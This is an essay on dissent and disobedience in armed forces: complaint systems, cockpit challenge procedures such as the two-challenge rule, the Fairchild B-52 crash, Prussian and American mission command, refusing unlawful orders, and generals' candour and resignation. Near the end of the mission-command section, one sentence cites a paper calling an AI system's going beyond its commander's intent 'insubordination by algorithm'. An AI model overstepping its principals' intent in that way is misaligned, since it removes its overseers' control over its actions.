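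German law follows this reasoning for punishments, so a timely complaint postpones them. A soldier cannot get back the days he has spent in disciplinary arrest, and serving them a few weeks later seldom harms the army. Postponement has become more important since the 2024 reform, which lets superiors impose any minor punishment in a "strict" form that they announce to the soldier's comrades of the same rank and above, because public shame is also hard to undo.

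### Do complaints make soldiers more obedient?

Supporters of complaint systems often say that these systems improve obedience, because a soldier who can file a complaint has less reason to refuse an order. This is plausible for everyday grievances. The sergeant whose leave was cancelled risks a conviction if she walks out, but may get her ten days back if she stays and complains.

There is little direct evidence from armies, and the best support comes from civilians. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler studied people's dealings with the police and courts in Chicago. He found that those who thought the procedures fair were more likely to accept the authorities as legitimate and to say that they obeyed the law. They valued being able to put their case even when they had little influence on the result, but only if they thought the official had considered what they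 said. If soldiers are similar, leaving a complaint unanswered for more than a year could do more damage than having no complaints procedure, because the complainant learns that nobody is listening.

The Wehrmacht does not fit the claim well. Its complaint system wore people out, yet its soldiers obeyed to the end of a lost war, partly because its courts had thousands of them shot. An army can evidently get obedience without hearing grievances. The better argument for a complaints procedure is that it gets obedience with less fear and lets senior officers find out which commanders give bad orders.

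A complaint procedure can also encourage disobedience if soldiers misunderstand it. The counter-intelligence sergeant might have given up the app sooner if he hadn't believed that his complaint protected him. His is only one case, but it suggests that instructors should be as careful to teach that a complaint doesn't suspend an order as they are to teach the right to complain.

The claim is weakest for soldiers who object on behalf of someone else. The promise of a later review gives the mortar sergeant no good reason to fire on people she believes are civilians. If it reassures her enough to fire, it has made her more obedient when the army most needed her to hesitate.

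## Challenge procedures in military crews

A copilot who sees the aircraft heading for a ridge has no time to file a complaint. For such emergencies, armed forces have borrowed a method from the airlines. A junior crew member challenges the senior one in steps, using words both have practised, and takes over the controls if nothing changes. Few other forms of graded dissent let a subordinate overrule a superior immediately.

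### From the airlines to the armed forces

Several airline accidents in the 1970s happened even though someone in the cockpit had doubts. At Tenerife in March 1977, the captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began his take-off in fog while another 747 was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain emphatically said yes, and nobody pressed the point. The collision killed 583 people. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing-gear fault. His copilot and flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times, but neither said plainly that they had to land at once. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

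NASA, which researches aviation as well as space, held a workshop on such accidents in 1979. United launched the first course in what became known as crew resource management in 1981. According to Psych Safety's summary of *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, the course came almost unchanged from corporate management training, with psychological tests and games unrelated to flying, and pilots dismissed it as charm school. After another NASA workshop in 1986, the courses focused more on work in the cockpit. The paper recommends presenting the training as a way to manage error. Everyone makes mistakes, including captains, so crews learn to avoid them, catch them and limit the damage. This makes it easier for a junior to justify speaking up, because a challenge becomes a routine check rather than a judgment of the captain.

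The US Army's aviation centre set up a working group on crew coordination in 1991, and the army then added the subject to the training and evaluation of its helicopter crews. Ships' officers learn a similar method called bridge resource management. The US Navy also expects "forceful backup" from everyone on watch, which means continuing to point out a danger until someone deals with it.

Questioning a superior is hard in front of an audience. In February 2001 the captain of the submarine USS *Greeneville*, with civilian guests on board, hurried through a periscope search before demonstrating an emergency ascent. His second-in-command thought the search was too short but did not say so. The submarine came up under a Japanese training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, and nine people died. In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer wards, staff also found it exceptionally hard to point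 out a colleague's error when patients, relatives or other staff were present.

### Graded assertiveness

Many juniors hint at a problem and go no further. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, whose work includes *Error-Challenging Strategies* (2000), gave captains and first officers written situations, such as a storm straight ahead on the weather radar, and asked what they would say to the other pilot. Captains tended to give commands, while first officers tended to hint, for instance by remarking that the storm looked bad. Asked which wordings would work best, pilots favoured ones that named the problem and treated it as the whole crew's, such as "We need to turn right about now." Pilots may write down bolder words than they would use in a cockpit.

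Graded assertiveness gives a junior crew member something more to say when a hint doesn't work. For example, a helicopter copilot might see power lines ahead after the pilot has descended to 200 feet on a route with a 500-foot minimum.

A crew member can begin with a question, such as "What's our minimum altitude here?" If the pilot has lost track, this is enough, and it does neither of them any harm. But he may take it as a request for information, answer "five hundred", and fly on. The staff in the cancer study often relied on questions, or on gestures and other silent signals, which did not always work.

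If the question fails, she states her concern and the facts behind it: "I'm concerned. We're at 200 feet and there are wires ahead." He now knows she is worried, and he can check both facts himself.

An explicit challenge also tells the pilot what to do: "Sir, we're too low. Climb to 500 feet now." Crews rehearse this because it sounds like a subordinate giving an order. The crew member should use the pilot's name or title, because a pilot concentrating on something else may not notice that she is talking to him.

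The last level is emergency action. She says "I have the controls" and climbs.

A copilot does not have to go through the levels of challenge in order. If the aircraft is ten seconds from the wires, she should start with the explicit challenge, and if it is two seconds away, she should climb. The levels are most useful when there is time, because most senior crew members correct themselves after a question, and people would soon stop listening to a copilot who opened every conversation with a command.

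### The two-challenge rule

The two-challenge rule tells a copilot when to stop talking and act, which graded assertiveness does not. The Flight Safety Foundation (1988) reprints the version that United Airlines wrote and most crews had adopted. Crew members should have "a high index of suspicion of a subtle incapacitation" when a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two verbal communications. If the aircraft has already deviated significantly from standard procedure or its standard flight path, one unanswered call is enough. Most flight managers added that the pilot who is not flying takes over if the safety of the flight is about to be compromised.

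A challenge has to be a clear question or statement about something specific, so that a lack of response signals a problem. In the U.S. Army's *Crew Coordination Saved the Day*, an aviator describes asking the other pilot twice whether he saw a nearby helicopter, then taking the controls when he got no answer. He knew that the crew had stopped following its normal procedures, but he found out only later what was wrong.

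An adequate answer is harder to define. Silence is not adequate, and neither is "roger" if the aircraft keeps descending. "I have the wires, climbing" is adequate if the pilot then climbs. The difficult case is the pilot who replies "I know, we're fine" and stays at 200 feet. He has heard and understood her, but United's wording doesn't settle whether his response is appropriate. The flight managers' addition is more useful here because it depends on the danger, not on how well he talks.

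The two-challenge rule suits an aircraft with two sets of controls much better than it suits a hospital or a ship. Hospitals use the rule differently because an anaesthetist cannot take the scalpel from a surgeon. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training exercise for anaesthetists, follows an American programme in which the second challenge should at least make the surgeon acknowledge the concern. If that doesn't resolve it, the anaesthetist can use stronger phrases ("I am uncomfortable", "This is a safety issue"), go up the chain of command or call a supervisor. A ship's captain is also hard to replace quickly. US Navy regulations let a subordinate relieve a captain only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and normally only with permission from above.

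The reason for presuming incapacity rather than error comes from research on pilots who fall ill in flight. In *Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation*, Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) had captains feign a subtle incapacity during simulated approaches in bad weather. In roughly a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. A pilot who is short of oxygen, having a small stroke or staring at a single instrument may sit upright and look normal, and the only sign may be that he doesn't answer properly.

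The presumption also lets the copilot act without first having to show that the pilot is wrong, or why, and without calling him a bad pilot. If he was only distracted, he can take the controls back a minute later without either of them losing face. By contrast, a German official who remonstrates has to tell her superior that his instruction is illegal.

Crews agree on the rule before they fly. The army aviator and his colleague had discussed it thoroughly when they started flying together. This matters for rank because a pilot in command who has accepted the rule on the ground has authorised the takeover in advance, so a copilot who follows it is carrying out his instructions. She is still responsible for what she does with the aircraft, and if no recorder is running, it may be her word against his that she challenged him twice.

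A pilot keeps flying while he considers an ordinary challenge. American military training flights have a stronger call, "knock it off", which any participant can make. Everyone, whatever their rank, must then stop manoeuvring and discuss the reason afterwards.

These procedures don't help when crew members keep their doubts to themselves. In January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The official American investigation, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), mainly blamed the helicopter route and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots seeing each other. But it also found that the helicopter's instructor pilot was probably unsure which lights belonged to the airliner and did not tell the pilot beside him, even though he taught crew coordination and had held a class five days earlier.

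### What the training changes

American accident investigators reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. Their 1994 report found that someone had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake in 31 of them, and that the captain was flying in 30. The review covered only accidents, so it cannot show how often a challenge prevented one.

The evidence that training helps is strongest for attitudes and simulated flights. *Team Training in High-risk Contexts*, a review for American health care, lists more safety-conscious attitudes, better communication, coordination and decisions, and better handling of errors. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Attitudes are easy to measure, usually with a questionnaire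 at the end of the course, when participants know which answers the instructors want. Behaviour is better evidence, but most researchers measure it in a simulator, where the crew expects trouble.

In an early attempt to judge crews by what they did, Army researchers had twenty Black Hawk helicopter crews plan and fly a simulated mission, recorded how the crews talked, and measured how well they navigated and avoided threats. Leedom and Simon (1995), in *Improving Team Coordination*, later reported that training in specific behaviours improved both coordination and performance in simulated missions. These findings are useful as evidence about teamwork in general, but less useful as evidence of whether a warrant officer will contradict a colonel, because flying a good mission rarely requires it.

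The best tests of whether training makes people challenge others more come from medicine, and their results conflict. Pian-Smith, Simon, Minehart and colleagues in Boston gave trainee anaesthetists a simulated obstetric case, taught them the two-challenge rule, and then gave them another case. The trainees challenged other doctors more often and more effectively afterwards, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Raemer and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in a randomised trial, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. They assigned 71 fully qualified anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first spoke up no more than the others. The trial is the better test, though it may show only that one short workshop does little for experienced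 doctors with settled habits.

Exercises also tend to make the senior too reasonable. In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy*, 83 nursing students had to question a senior nurse who gave them wrong information about where to place an injection, and then repeat their concern. The senior nurse corrected the mistake after two challenges. Students learn what to say and that they can bear to say it, but not what to do when someone won't listen.

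Nobody has shown convincingly that crew resource management training prevents accidents. Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts in *Team Training in the Skies* and could not tell whether the training had made flying safer. Major accidents are too rare to compare trained and untrained crews, and airlines introduced better warning systems over the same years. Training that makes copilots speak up earlier probably has some effect on safety, but an armed force that adopts it is relying mainly on that reasoning and on simulator results.

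### The Fairchild B-52

On 24 June 1994 a B-52 bomber crashed at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State while practising for an air show, killing four people, after years of warnings about its pilot. The fullest account is *Darker Shades of Blue* by Kern (1995), an air force officer and aviator who drew on the testimony of 49 witnesses and eleven interviews of his own. The witnesses spoke after the deaths, so they had some reason to remember their warnings as clear and firm, but much of what they described had happened in public.

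Lieutenant Colonel Arthur "Bud" Holland headed the section that checked whether the wing's pilots met its standards. His superiors thought him one of the best B-52 pilots in the air force. From 1991, he broke the limits on bank, climb and height at air shows and ceremonies while the wing's commanders watched. At least two of them reprimanded him, but nobody recorded the reprimands, so each new commander started without that history. Younger pilots began to copy him.

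On 10 March 1994 Holland flew low passes over a bombing range near Yakima, where the minimum height was 500 feet. Captain Eric Jones, an instructor, was in the copilot's seat. Jones told Holland he was breaking the rules, but Holland continued. Jones then pretended to be ill to get the aircraft higher for a while, and said he needed practice so that he could fly some passes himself. When Holland took over again and went down to 50 feet, Jones told him they were well below the minimum and had to climb. Holland ignored him. As they approached a ridge, Jones called "climb-climb-climb" twice, then pulled back on the controls. He estimated that they cleared the ridge by about fifteen feet; another crew member put it at three. The navigators were shouting at Holland, who laughed.

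Jones did almost exactly what the two-challenge rule prescribes, and it probably saved everyone on board. He thought Holland had become fixated on the target, which is the kind of lapse the rule is meant to cover. But Holland's laughter suggests he was alert and enjoying himself. A copilot can treat such a pilot as incapacitated until the aircraft clears the ridge, but once the emergency is over, the pilot gets control back.

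Jones reported the flight the next day and told his superiors that he would never fly with Holland again, even if it ended his career as a pilot. Others in the squadron had already refused to fly with him. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mark McGeehan, asked the colonel in charge of flying operations to ground Holland. The colonel heard Holland's side, reprimanded him orally and let him keep flying. He had not watched the video of the flight, and he did not tell the wing commander about the request. An air force doctor later raised concerns with the wing's safety chief, who told him that Holland was a good pilot and had done the manoeuvres before.

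McGeehan then decided that his crews would fly with Holland only if he himself was on board. He was in the copilot's seat on 24 June when Holland made a tight turn around the control tower at 250 feet. The aircraft banked past 90 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing all four officers on board. The other two were the wing's second-in-command, who was there as a safety observer, and another officer. Nobody could have recovered from the stall at that height, so McGeehan would have had to take the controls before the turn became steep.

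The warnings in the cockpit had an effect at Yakima because Jones could act on them, whereas the colonel who received the warnings on the ground was free to ignore them all. No equivalent of the two-challenge rule transfers a decision to someone else when a commander fails to respond to warnings.

Bringhurst and Palombi, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, propose screening future pilots better, training crews and commanders to recognise and deal with abusive senior pilots, and allowing anonymous reporting. Anonymity would have added little at Fairchild, where people had complained under their own names and the commanders had seen the air shows. Training the commanders looks more promising, provided they also have to put their decisions in writing and pass them on to their successors.

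### Mistakes and illegal orders

Crew challenge works mainly because the senior pilot shares the danger and, unlike Holland, usually wants the copilot to tell him if they are about to hit something. Both can see the altimeter and look through the windscreen, so he can check her claim in less time than it would take to argue about it. The problem usually develops over seconds or minutes, which leaves time for two short sentences but not for consulting a higher headquarters.

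An order to do something illegal may have none of these features. Suppose the commander of a helicopter gunship tells his gunner to fire on some people running from a truck. If the commander has mistaken children for fighters, the gunner can say "Those are children," as he would point out any other error. The commander can look again, and he will probably be horrified. Challenges work well for illegal orders that result from mistakes like this.

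But the commander may look again and say "I know. Fire." The gunner has then had a prompt and coherent answer, and nothing suggests that the commander is incapacitated. Because the children are in danger and not the crew, self-preservation will not make him listen. If the doubt is about the law rather than what they can see, looking again won't settle it.

The gunner also doesn't need to take over, because he can prevent the killing by not firing, which the law requires of him when an order is manifestly unlawful. A copilot who does nothing as the ridge approaches dies with the rest of the crew, so the rule has to give her a way to act against the pilot's wishes. Crew training could mislead the gunner, though, because a clear answer usually settles a challenge in the cockpit, and a gunner with that habit may wrongly accept "I know" as a sufficient answer.

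## Mission command and departing from the letter of an order

Captain Jones pulled the B-52 up because the pilot beside him would not listen. Subordinates also have to act alone when a superior would listen but is out of reach, and an order can prepare them for this by stating its purpose. Suppose a captain orders his mortar sergeant to fire on a farmhouse at six o'clock. If he adds that she is to silence a machine gun in the house so that a platoon can cross the field, she can judge at six whether firing still makes sense. Superiors who use mission command must explain the purpose of a task, and they expect subordinates to change the task when it no longer serves that purpose.

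### Prussian stories and Prussian regulations

The German name for mission command is *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". Small Wars Journal quotes Captain Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer at the US Army's infantry school in the 1930s, as telling the Americans that a German commander simply receives a mission, and "how it shall be carried out is his problem".

The most famous Prussian case of justified disobedience dates from 1812, when General Ludwig Yorck commanded the corps that King Frederick William III, Napoleon's reluctant ally, had sent to help invade Russia. As the French retreated, Yorck signed an agreement with a Russian general at Tauroggen, in what is now Lithuania, that made his corps neutral. He had no authority to do this, and he told the king he was willing to be executed if he had done wrong. The king disowned the agreement and ordered Yorck's dismissal, but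 by the following March Prussia had changed sides and a commission had cleared him.

Yorck is a poor model for mission command because he replaced the king's purpose with his own view of what Prussia needed, rather than finding a better way to achieve that purpose. His less famous work on the infantry regulations of 1812 is more relevant. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, credits him with most of these regulations, under which skirmishers, who fought in loose lines ahead of the main body, had to rely largely on their own judgement.

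Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, extended this independence to generals. Armies had grown too large for one man to watch, and messages took hours to arrive. His instructions of 1869 told commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary, and called it absurd for an officer to wait for orders when nobody could give any. But they added that an officer is usually most useful when he carries out his superior's will. The infantry regulations of 1906 required a subordinate to change or disregard an order that events had made obsolete, to report that he had done so, and to bear full responsibility.

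Later admirers simplified this history. The historian David Stahel notes in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* that the word *Auftragstaktik* first appeared in German military publications in the 1890s, some twenty years after Moltke's wars. In a favourite anecdote, a general tells a staff officer that the king gave him his rank so that he would know when to disobey. The story comes from an essay by Prince Friedrich Karl, a Prussian corps commander, who did not explain the circumstances. Many officers also opposed the idea because they feared that attacks under modern rifle fire would fall apart without uniform drill, and the argument continued into the early twentieth century.

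The German army also did not practise *Auftragstaktik* consistently once the regulations required it. An article on Task & Purpose, an American military news site, describes German command as centralised by default, with only a few months of real *Auftragstaktik*. Stahel reports a study by the historian Marco Sigg of three German divisions in the Second World War, whose junior commanders seldom acted without consulting a superior. Senior officers could direct them closely because they had radios and usually led from the front. In 1944 a German training chief said the right proportion was 5% deviation from orders and 95% adherence.

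### Intent, initiative and risk

The latest edition of the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces mission command to these Prussian reforms. The central idea is the commander's intent, a statement of what an operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends. The commander should write it himself, keep it to a brief paragraph, and if possible deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask about it. Soldiers two levels below him should be able to remember it without looking at the order.

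Disciplined initiative is the duty to act within that intent. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation, and then do what will achieve the intent. The manual requires this rather than just allowing it, so a sergeant who shells an empty farmhouse because she was ordered to has failed in her duty.

Commanders have to accept the risk that subordinates will sometimes choose badly. The manual distinguishes this from gambling, which means risking the force without reasonable information about the likely result. It also divides responsibility differently from the 1906 regulations. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use the freedom he gives them, but he remains responsible for what they do with it.

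### Deciding to depart from an order

Suppose that at ten to six the sergeant sees the machine-gun crew leave the farmhouse and set up in an orchard nearby.

She has to decide whether the situation has really changed. In the German practice that Sonnenberger describes, the test is whether the superior would have given the same order if he had known what she knows. The captain chose the house because the gun was in it, so he almost certainly would not have. If he had told her that the crew might move and that he wanted the house destroyed anyway, their move would not count as a change, and her preference for the orchard would be an ordinary disagreement.

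She then tries to reach him. If the radio works, she can ask in a few seconds, and he can adjust what everyone else is doing. If it is dead, or the platoon is about to start across the field, she must decide for herself. According to the manual, a subordinate who is unsure whether to call or to seize a passing opportunity should act, as long as she stays within the commander's intent.

Shelling the orchard would serve the captain's purpose, but it could wreck another part of his plan. Under the manual, subordinates should weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the whole operation. In August 1870 General Steinmetz, whose army was supposed to strike the French in the flank, marched straight at them instead. He blocked roads reserved for a neighbouring Prussian army and ruined a plan to encircle the French near the border. The sergeant may not know whether the captain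 has sent a squad through the orchard. If she cannot rule that out, she could fire smoke into the field, which would hide the platoon with much less danger to anyone she cannot see. She also has to look for civilians in the orchard, just as she would at the house.

Finally, she must tell the captain as soon as she can, by runner if necessary, because he may be about to send men into a farmhouse that he thinks she has shelled. Telling him also lets him overrule her. The manual encourages subordinates to report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander forbids it. His silence then counts as consent, unlike silence after an ordinary question.

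If someone later accuses her of disobedience, she can argue that the captain's order included its purpose and that she carried it out. That argument is much easier to make if he stated the purpose aloud. The Austrian exception for orders that events have overtaken would give her firmer protection.

### Disciplined disobedience

General Mark Milley, then the head of the US Army, made the best-known recent case for departing from the letter of an order in a speech in Washington in May 2017. *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports his example of an officer who is ordered to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but finds the enemy on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 without having to call back for permission. He expected future enemies to jam radios and scatter American units, leaving junior officers unable to call. He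 defended the idea again in January 2019, after the president had picked him to chair the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Breaking Defense, 2019).

The word "disobedience" is slightly misleading, because the officer who takes Hill 102 obeys the more important half of his order, its purpose. Milley also gave too little attention to calling the commander first. Officers who ask about everything may well freeze when the radio fails, which is a good reason to make them practise without it. In battle, though, Hill 102 may be another company's objective, or the artillery may be about to hit it, and an officer with a working radio could find that out by calling.

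A more serious objection is that armies praise initiative when it succeeds and punish it when it fails. The critics' best evidence comes from Milley, whom Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* (2017) quotes as saying that subordinates who achieve the purpose deserve a medal, and "if they fail, you fire them". He later allowed more room for failure in less important things, but not for losing a battle. A teacher at the Army War College, which trains senior officers, asked whether the army would stand by an officer who lost contact, used his initiative, and ended up with heavy casualties or hit his own side. The teacher thought the army had not settled this. The 2019 manual does not quite settle it either, since the mistakes it tells commanders to underwrite are those that subordinates make in training.

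An officer who expects dismissal if he fails will be tempted to take Hill 101 even though it is empty, because he can at least point to his orders. The Prussian general staff tried to avoid this. In 1864 Friedrich Karl attacked the Danes at Missunde a day early and failed, with nearly 200 casualties, but the staff praised his enterprise in its published history. Since he was the king's nephew, his treatment is weak evidence of how a captain would have fared.

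Sonnenberger observes that the historical examples suggest people can judge whether a departure was justified only by its result, and he wants limits that are clear beforehand. In the mortar sergeant's case, a superior could apply such limits by asking what she knew at ten to six, whether she tried the radio, what she thought the fire was for and when she told him. She can answer these questions even if the platoon was caught in the field. The superior will still know how the attack ended, which will probably influence his judgement, but these questions are fairer than asking only whether she succeeded.

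### How much freedom junior leaders get

Most of the American evidence suggests that junior leaders get less freedom than they are supposed to have under the doctrine. Milley himself said that the army told subordinates too precisely what to do "all the time". Another War College teacher told Breaking Defense about generals who watched a single platoon on a drone feed and asked for its radio frequency, but also about a commander who set the limits and left the method to him. The teacher thought that the amount of freedom depended mostly on personality. These are anecdotes from people who wanted the army to change.

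Paperwork and compulsory training restrict junior leaders even when nobody is supervising them. According to War Room, the War College's online journal, student research projects at the college identified bureaucracy in garrison as one of the obstacles to mission command. *Stifled Innovation?* (2002), by Leonard Wong, a researcher there, found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. The figure is old and measures peacetime planning, not freedom in battle, but it still matters because a lieutenant who has never chosen how to train her own platoon has had little practice in the judgement she will need when she loses radio contact in battle.

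### Serving a purpose and rejecting it

Mission command lets a subordinate depart from her commander's instructions to better serve his purpose, but it gives her no grounds for rejecting that purpose. If the mortar sergeant thinks the attack across the field is a mistake, she can say so, and she may have other ways to object, but she cannot claim to be using initiative if she aims her fire to make the attack fail. Senior officers who think a policy unwise face a different problem, because they dispute the purpose itself.

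A vague purpose makes this limit easy to evade. Stahel describes German generals in the Second World War who followed their own plans and claimed to be carrying out orders "to destroy the enemy", a purpose that could justify almost any attack. A superior who wants disciplined initiative therefore has to state a purpose narrow enough to rule out some actions. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the term "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system going beyond its commander's intent. Whether a machine should infer intent at all is a separate question.

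Sonnenberger describes initiative that goes beyond the superior's intent, as when an officer meets an opportunity his commander never imagined, or sees that continuing will destroy his unit for almost no gain. No regulation spells this out, but Sonnenberger considers it a logical extension of the rule about changed situations. That is reasonable if the commander would obviously have changed his mind, because no sane commander wants to lose a company for nothing. It is more dangerous if the subordinate merely thinks the commander ought to change his mind, as Yorck did at Tauroggen.

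Mission command fails if the purpose of the order is criminal. Suppose the captain orders the sergeant to search a village and tells her that nobody there must live to report the company's position. She finds the houses empty, then sees the villagers hiding in a wood. Disciplined initiative would have her go into the wood and kill them, since the situation has changed, the radio is dead and killing them there would achieve what the captain wants. Understanding his intent better would only help her kill more of them. The only limit on her is the law, which applies whatever the order is for. She must refuse, and she should tell him so openly if she can reach him, because he may otherwise send someone else.

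In a more common case, the purpose is lawful but the method is not. The captain wants to reach a bridge by noon and tells her to shoot the prisoners who are slowing the platoon down. Because she knows his purpose, she can offer to leave two soldiers with the prisoners and take the rest to the bridge. But she must refuse to shoot the prisoners even if she finds no other way, for example because the platoon needs every soldier it has to reach the bridge in time.

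## Candour and loyal dissent among officers

Unlike the mortar sergeant, generals and admirals advise on whole wars and usually have weeks to argue before anyone gives an order. Loyal dissent means they may tell the decision-maker candidly what is wrong with a plan while he can still change it, but like her they must then carry out his lawful decision with full effort. Most writers on the subject accept this, but they disagree about what an officer may do after he has spoken candidly and lost the argument.

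### Before and after the decision

In 2015 the US Army's doctrine on its profession told soldiers to give civilian leaders candid expert advice, to keep it inside the policymaking process, and not to campaign for or against a policy in public. The army's leadership doctrine, as Maurer quotes it, adds that soldiers "reject and report illegal, unethical, or immoral orders or actions". The two passages conflict when an officer thinks a lawful operation is immoral, because the officer should carry it out under the first and reject it under the second.

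Officers can be candid without giving an opinion on everything. An essay on Just Security separates the legal question of whether the country can use force from the question of whether it should, and argues that military leaders can help with a limited part of the second. Suppose a president asks whether two weeks of bombing would reopen a blockaded port. A general can tell him that it would take nearer three months and that the navy would probably lose ships. The president decides whether the port is worth the ships. But the general fails the president by saying that the plan "carries some risk" when he expects it to fail.

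After the decision, an officer who argued against it has to do more than comply. A colonel who tells his battalion commanders that Washington wants this nonsense done by Friday has obeyed, but he has also implied that they need not try hard. He could instead say that he argued against the plan and now wants it done properly. Many officers would not mention the argument, because soldiers about to risk their lives gain little from hearing that their colonel had doubts.

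### Why civilians may decide wrongly

The classic account of civilian control is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He wanted politicians to leave officers alone in military matters, and officers in return to stay out of politics and obey whichever government held lawful authority. He thought an officer should explain the military consequences of each option, then carry out the government's choice even if he strongly disagreed with it. Huntington even criticised German officers who had resisted Hitler, saying they had forgotten that soldiers do not decide questions of war and peace. Many readers have taken this criticism as a reason to doubt his theory.

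Eliot Cohen, who writes on strategy and military history, thought Huntington's bargain left politicians too little to do. In *Supreme Command* (2002) he studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, all of whom questioned their generals relentlessly, even about military details. He called the relationship an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian has the final say. On this view, candour depends on civilians as much as on officers, since a general whom nobody questions can hold back a great deal without lying.

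In *Armed Servants* (2003) Peter Feaver, another political scientist, argued that officers should obey even decisions they think foolish, because civilians have a right to be wrong. A general may know better than the president how many lives a war will take, but not how many it is worth, and voters can remove the president. Feaver compares officers to employees, who may work as their employer wishes or shirk. An officer can shirk by leaking, dragging out the work, or inflating estimates until an unwelcome option looks impossible.

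The right to be wrong covers only lawful decisions, and voters can punish a mistake only if they hear about it. People also accept this right more easily under a president they like. In 2022 Feaver and General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, organised an open letter on the principles of civilian control. Dunlap (2023) points out that the letter did not name Donald Trump but implied criticisms its signers had already made of him. Dunlap also notes that political preferences influence people's views on civil-military relations.

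### Going to Congress

In the United States, Congress and the president share control of the armed forces. An officer who tells a senator that the defence secretary is mistaken may therefore be disloyal to one civilian authority while being candid with another.

The best-known argument for speaking up is H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), a history of the decisions that took the United States into Vietnam. McMaster, then an army officer, found that the Joint Chiefs of 1964 and 1965 doubted that gradually increasing the pressure on North Vietnam would work. Rivalry among the services, along with President Lyndon Johnson's wish for agreement, kept them from pressing these doubts on him, and they were no more candid with Congress. McMaster's evidence supports the lesson that the chiefs should have said what they believed before the decision and when lawmakers asked. It does not support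 the broader conclusion some officers drew, that the chiefs should have fought the policy.

Officers nominated for senior posts promise the Senate that they will give their personal views when asked, even if these differ from the administration's. On 25 February 2003, about three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, how many soldiers an occupation would need. Shinseki said several hundred thousand. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called such an estimate wildly off the mark. Shinseki retired on schedule that June, though many people believe he lost his job for his answer. The Pentagon had leaked the name of his intended successor more than a year before he retired.

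Shinseki's estimate looked much better than Wolfowitz's once Iraq descended into violence. But a civilian could reasonably have suspected him of using a high number to prevent the war, since armies have sometimes done this. Shinseki's best defence is that he answered a direct question and did not campaign for his figure afterwards. An officer who seeks out a sympathetic senator, by contrast, chooses his audience. If that became normal, the president's opponents would recruit generals, and the president would stop telling generals his plans.

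More recently, General Francis Donovan, who headed Southern Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that "the boat strikes aren't the answer" to cocaine smuggling, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Says Drug Boat Strikes "Aren't the Answer"* (2026). Southern Command runs most American operations in Latin America, and by then 45 American strikes on alleged drug boats had killed 157 people. Donovan was frank about how well the strikes worked, but he was also describing his command's own plan to attack whole trafficking networks, and he did not address whether the strikes were legal.

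### Resigning in protest

General Harold K. Johnson, the army's chief of staff during the escalation in Vietnam, is said to have regretted not resigning. In a well-known but poorly documented story, he set out for the White House to hand in his stars, then turned back because he thought he could do more good by staying.

Resignation is arguably the most honest of the disputed steps. It doesn't obstruct the president, who can appoint a general willing to carry out the plan, and the public learns that an expert thought the plan bad enough to give up his career over it.

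In September 2021, Senator Tom Cotton asked General Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, why he had not resigned after President Biden rejected his advice on Afghanistan. Milley replied that resigning merely because the president had not taken his advice would be an act of political defiance, and that his father had not had the choice of resigning at Iwo Jima. If chiefs resigned whenever they lost an argument, presidents would have to bargain with them over policy, and would soon appoint only officers who were sure to stay.

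Milley's reply is most convincing when an officer has simply lost the argument. It is weaker when he could not carry out the decision in good conscience, because he would probably do it badly if he stayed. Leaving quietly achieves little in either case. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold, the Joint Staff's director of operations, retired in 2002, partly because he opposed the coming invasion of Iraq. He did not explain himself publicly until 2006, when he wrote that he regretted his silence.

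### Criticising a policy in public

Newbold was one of several retired generals who called that spring for the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to leave office. Serving officers have much less freedom. In March 1951 General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, wrote to the Republican leader in the House of Representatives supporting a wider war against China than President Truman wanted. The congressman read the letter aloud in the House, and Truman dismissed MacArthur within a week. Huntington, Cohen and Feaver would all have backed Truman, since MacArthur was appealing to the public against a decision the president had already made.

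Voters can use the expertise of retired officers, who no longer carry out policy. In December 2026, nine months into the war with Iran, the retired admiral and special operations commander William McRaven discussed his essay "The Limits of American Power" in PBS News' *Retired Adm. McRaven warns against politicizing America's military* (2026). The essay describes leaders who overestimated what military force could achieve politically. A serving admiral could give much the same advice in private, but the public would not hear it.

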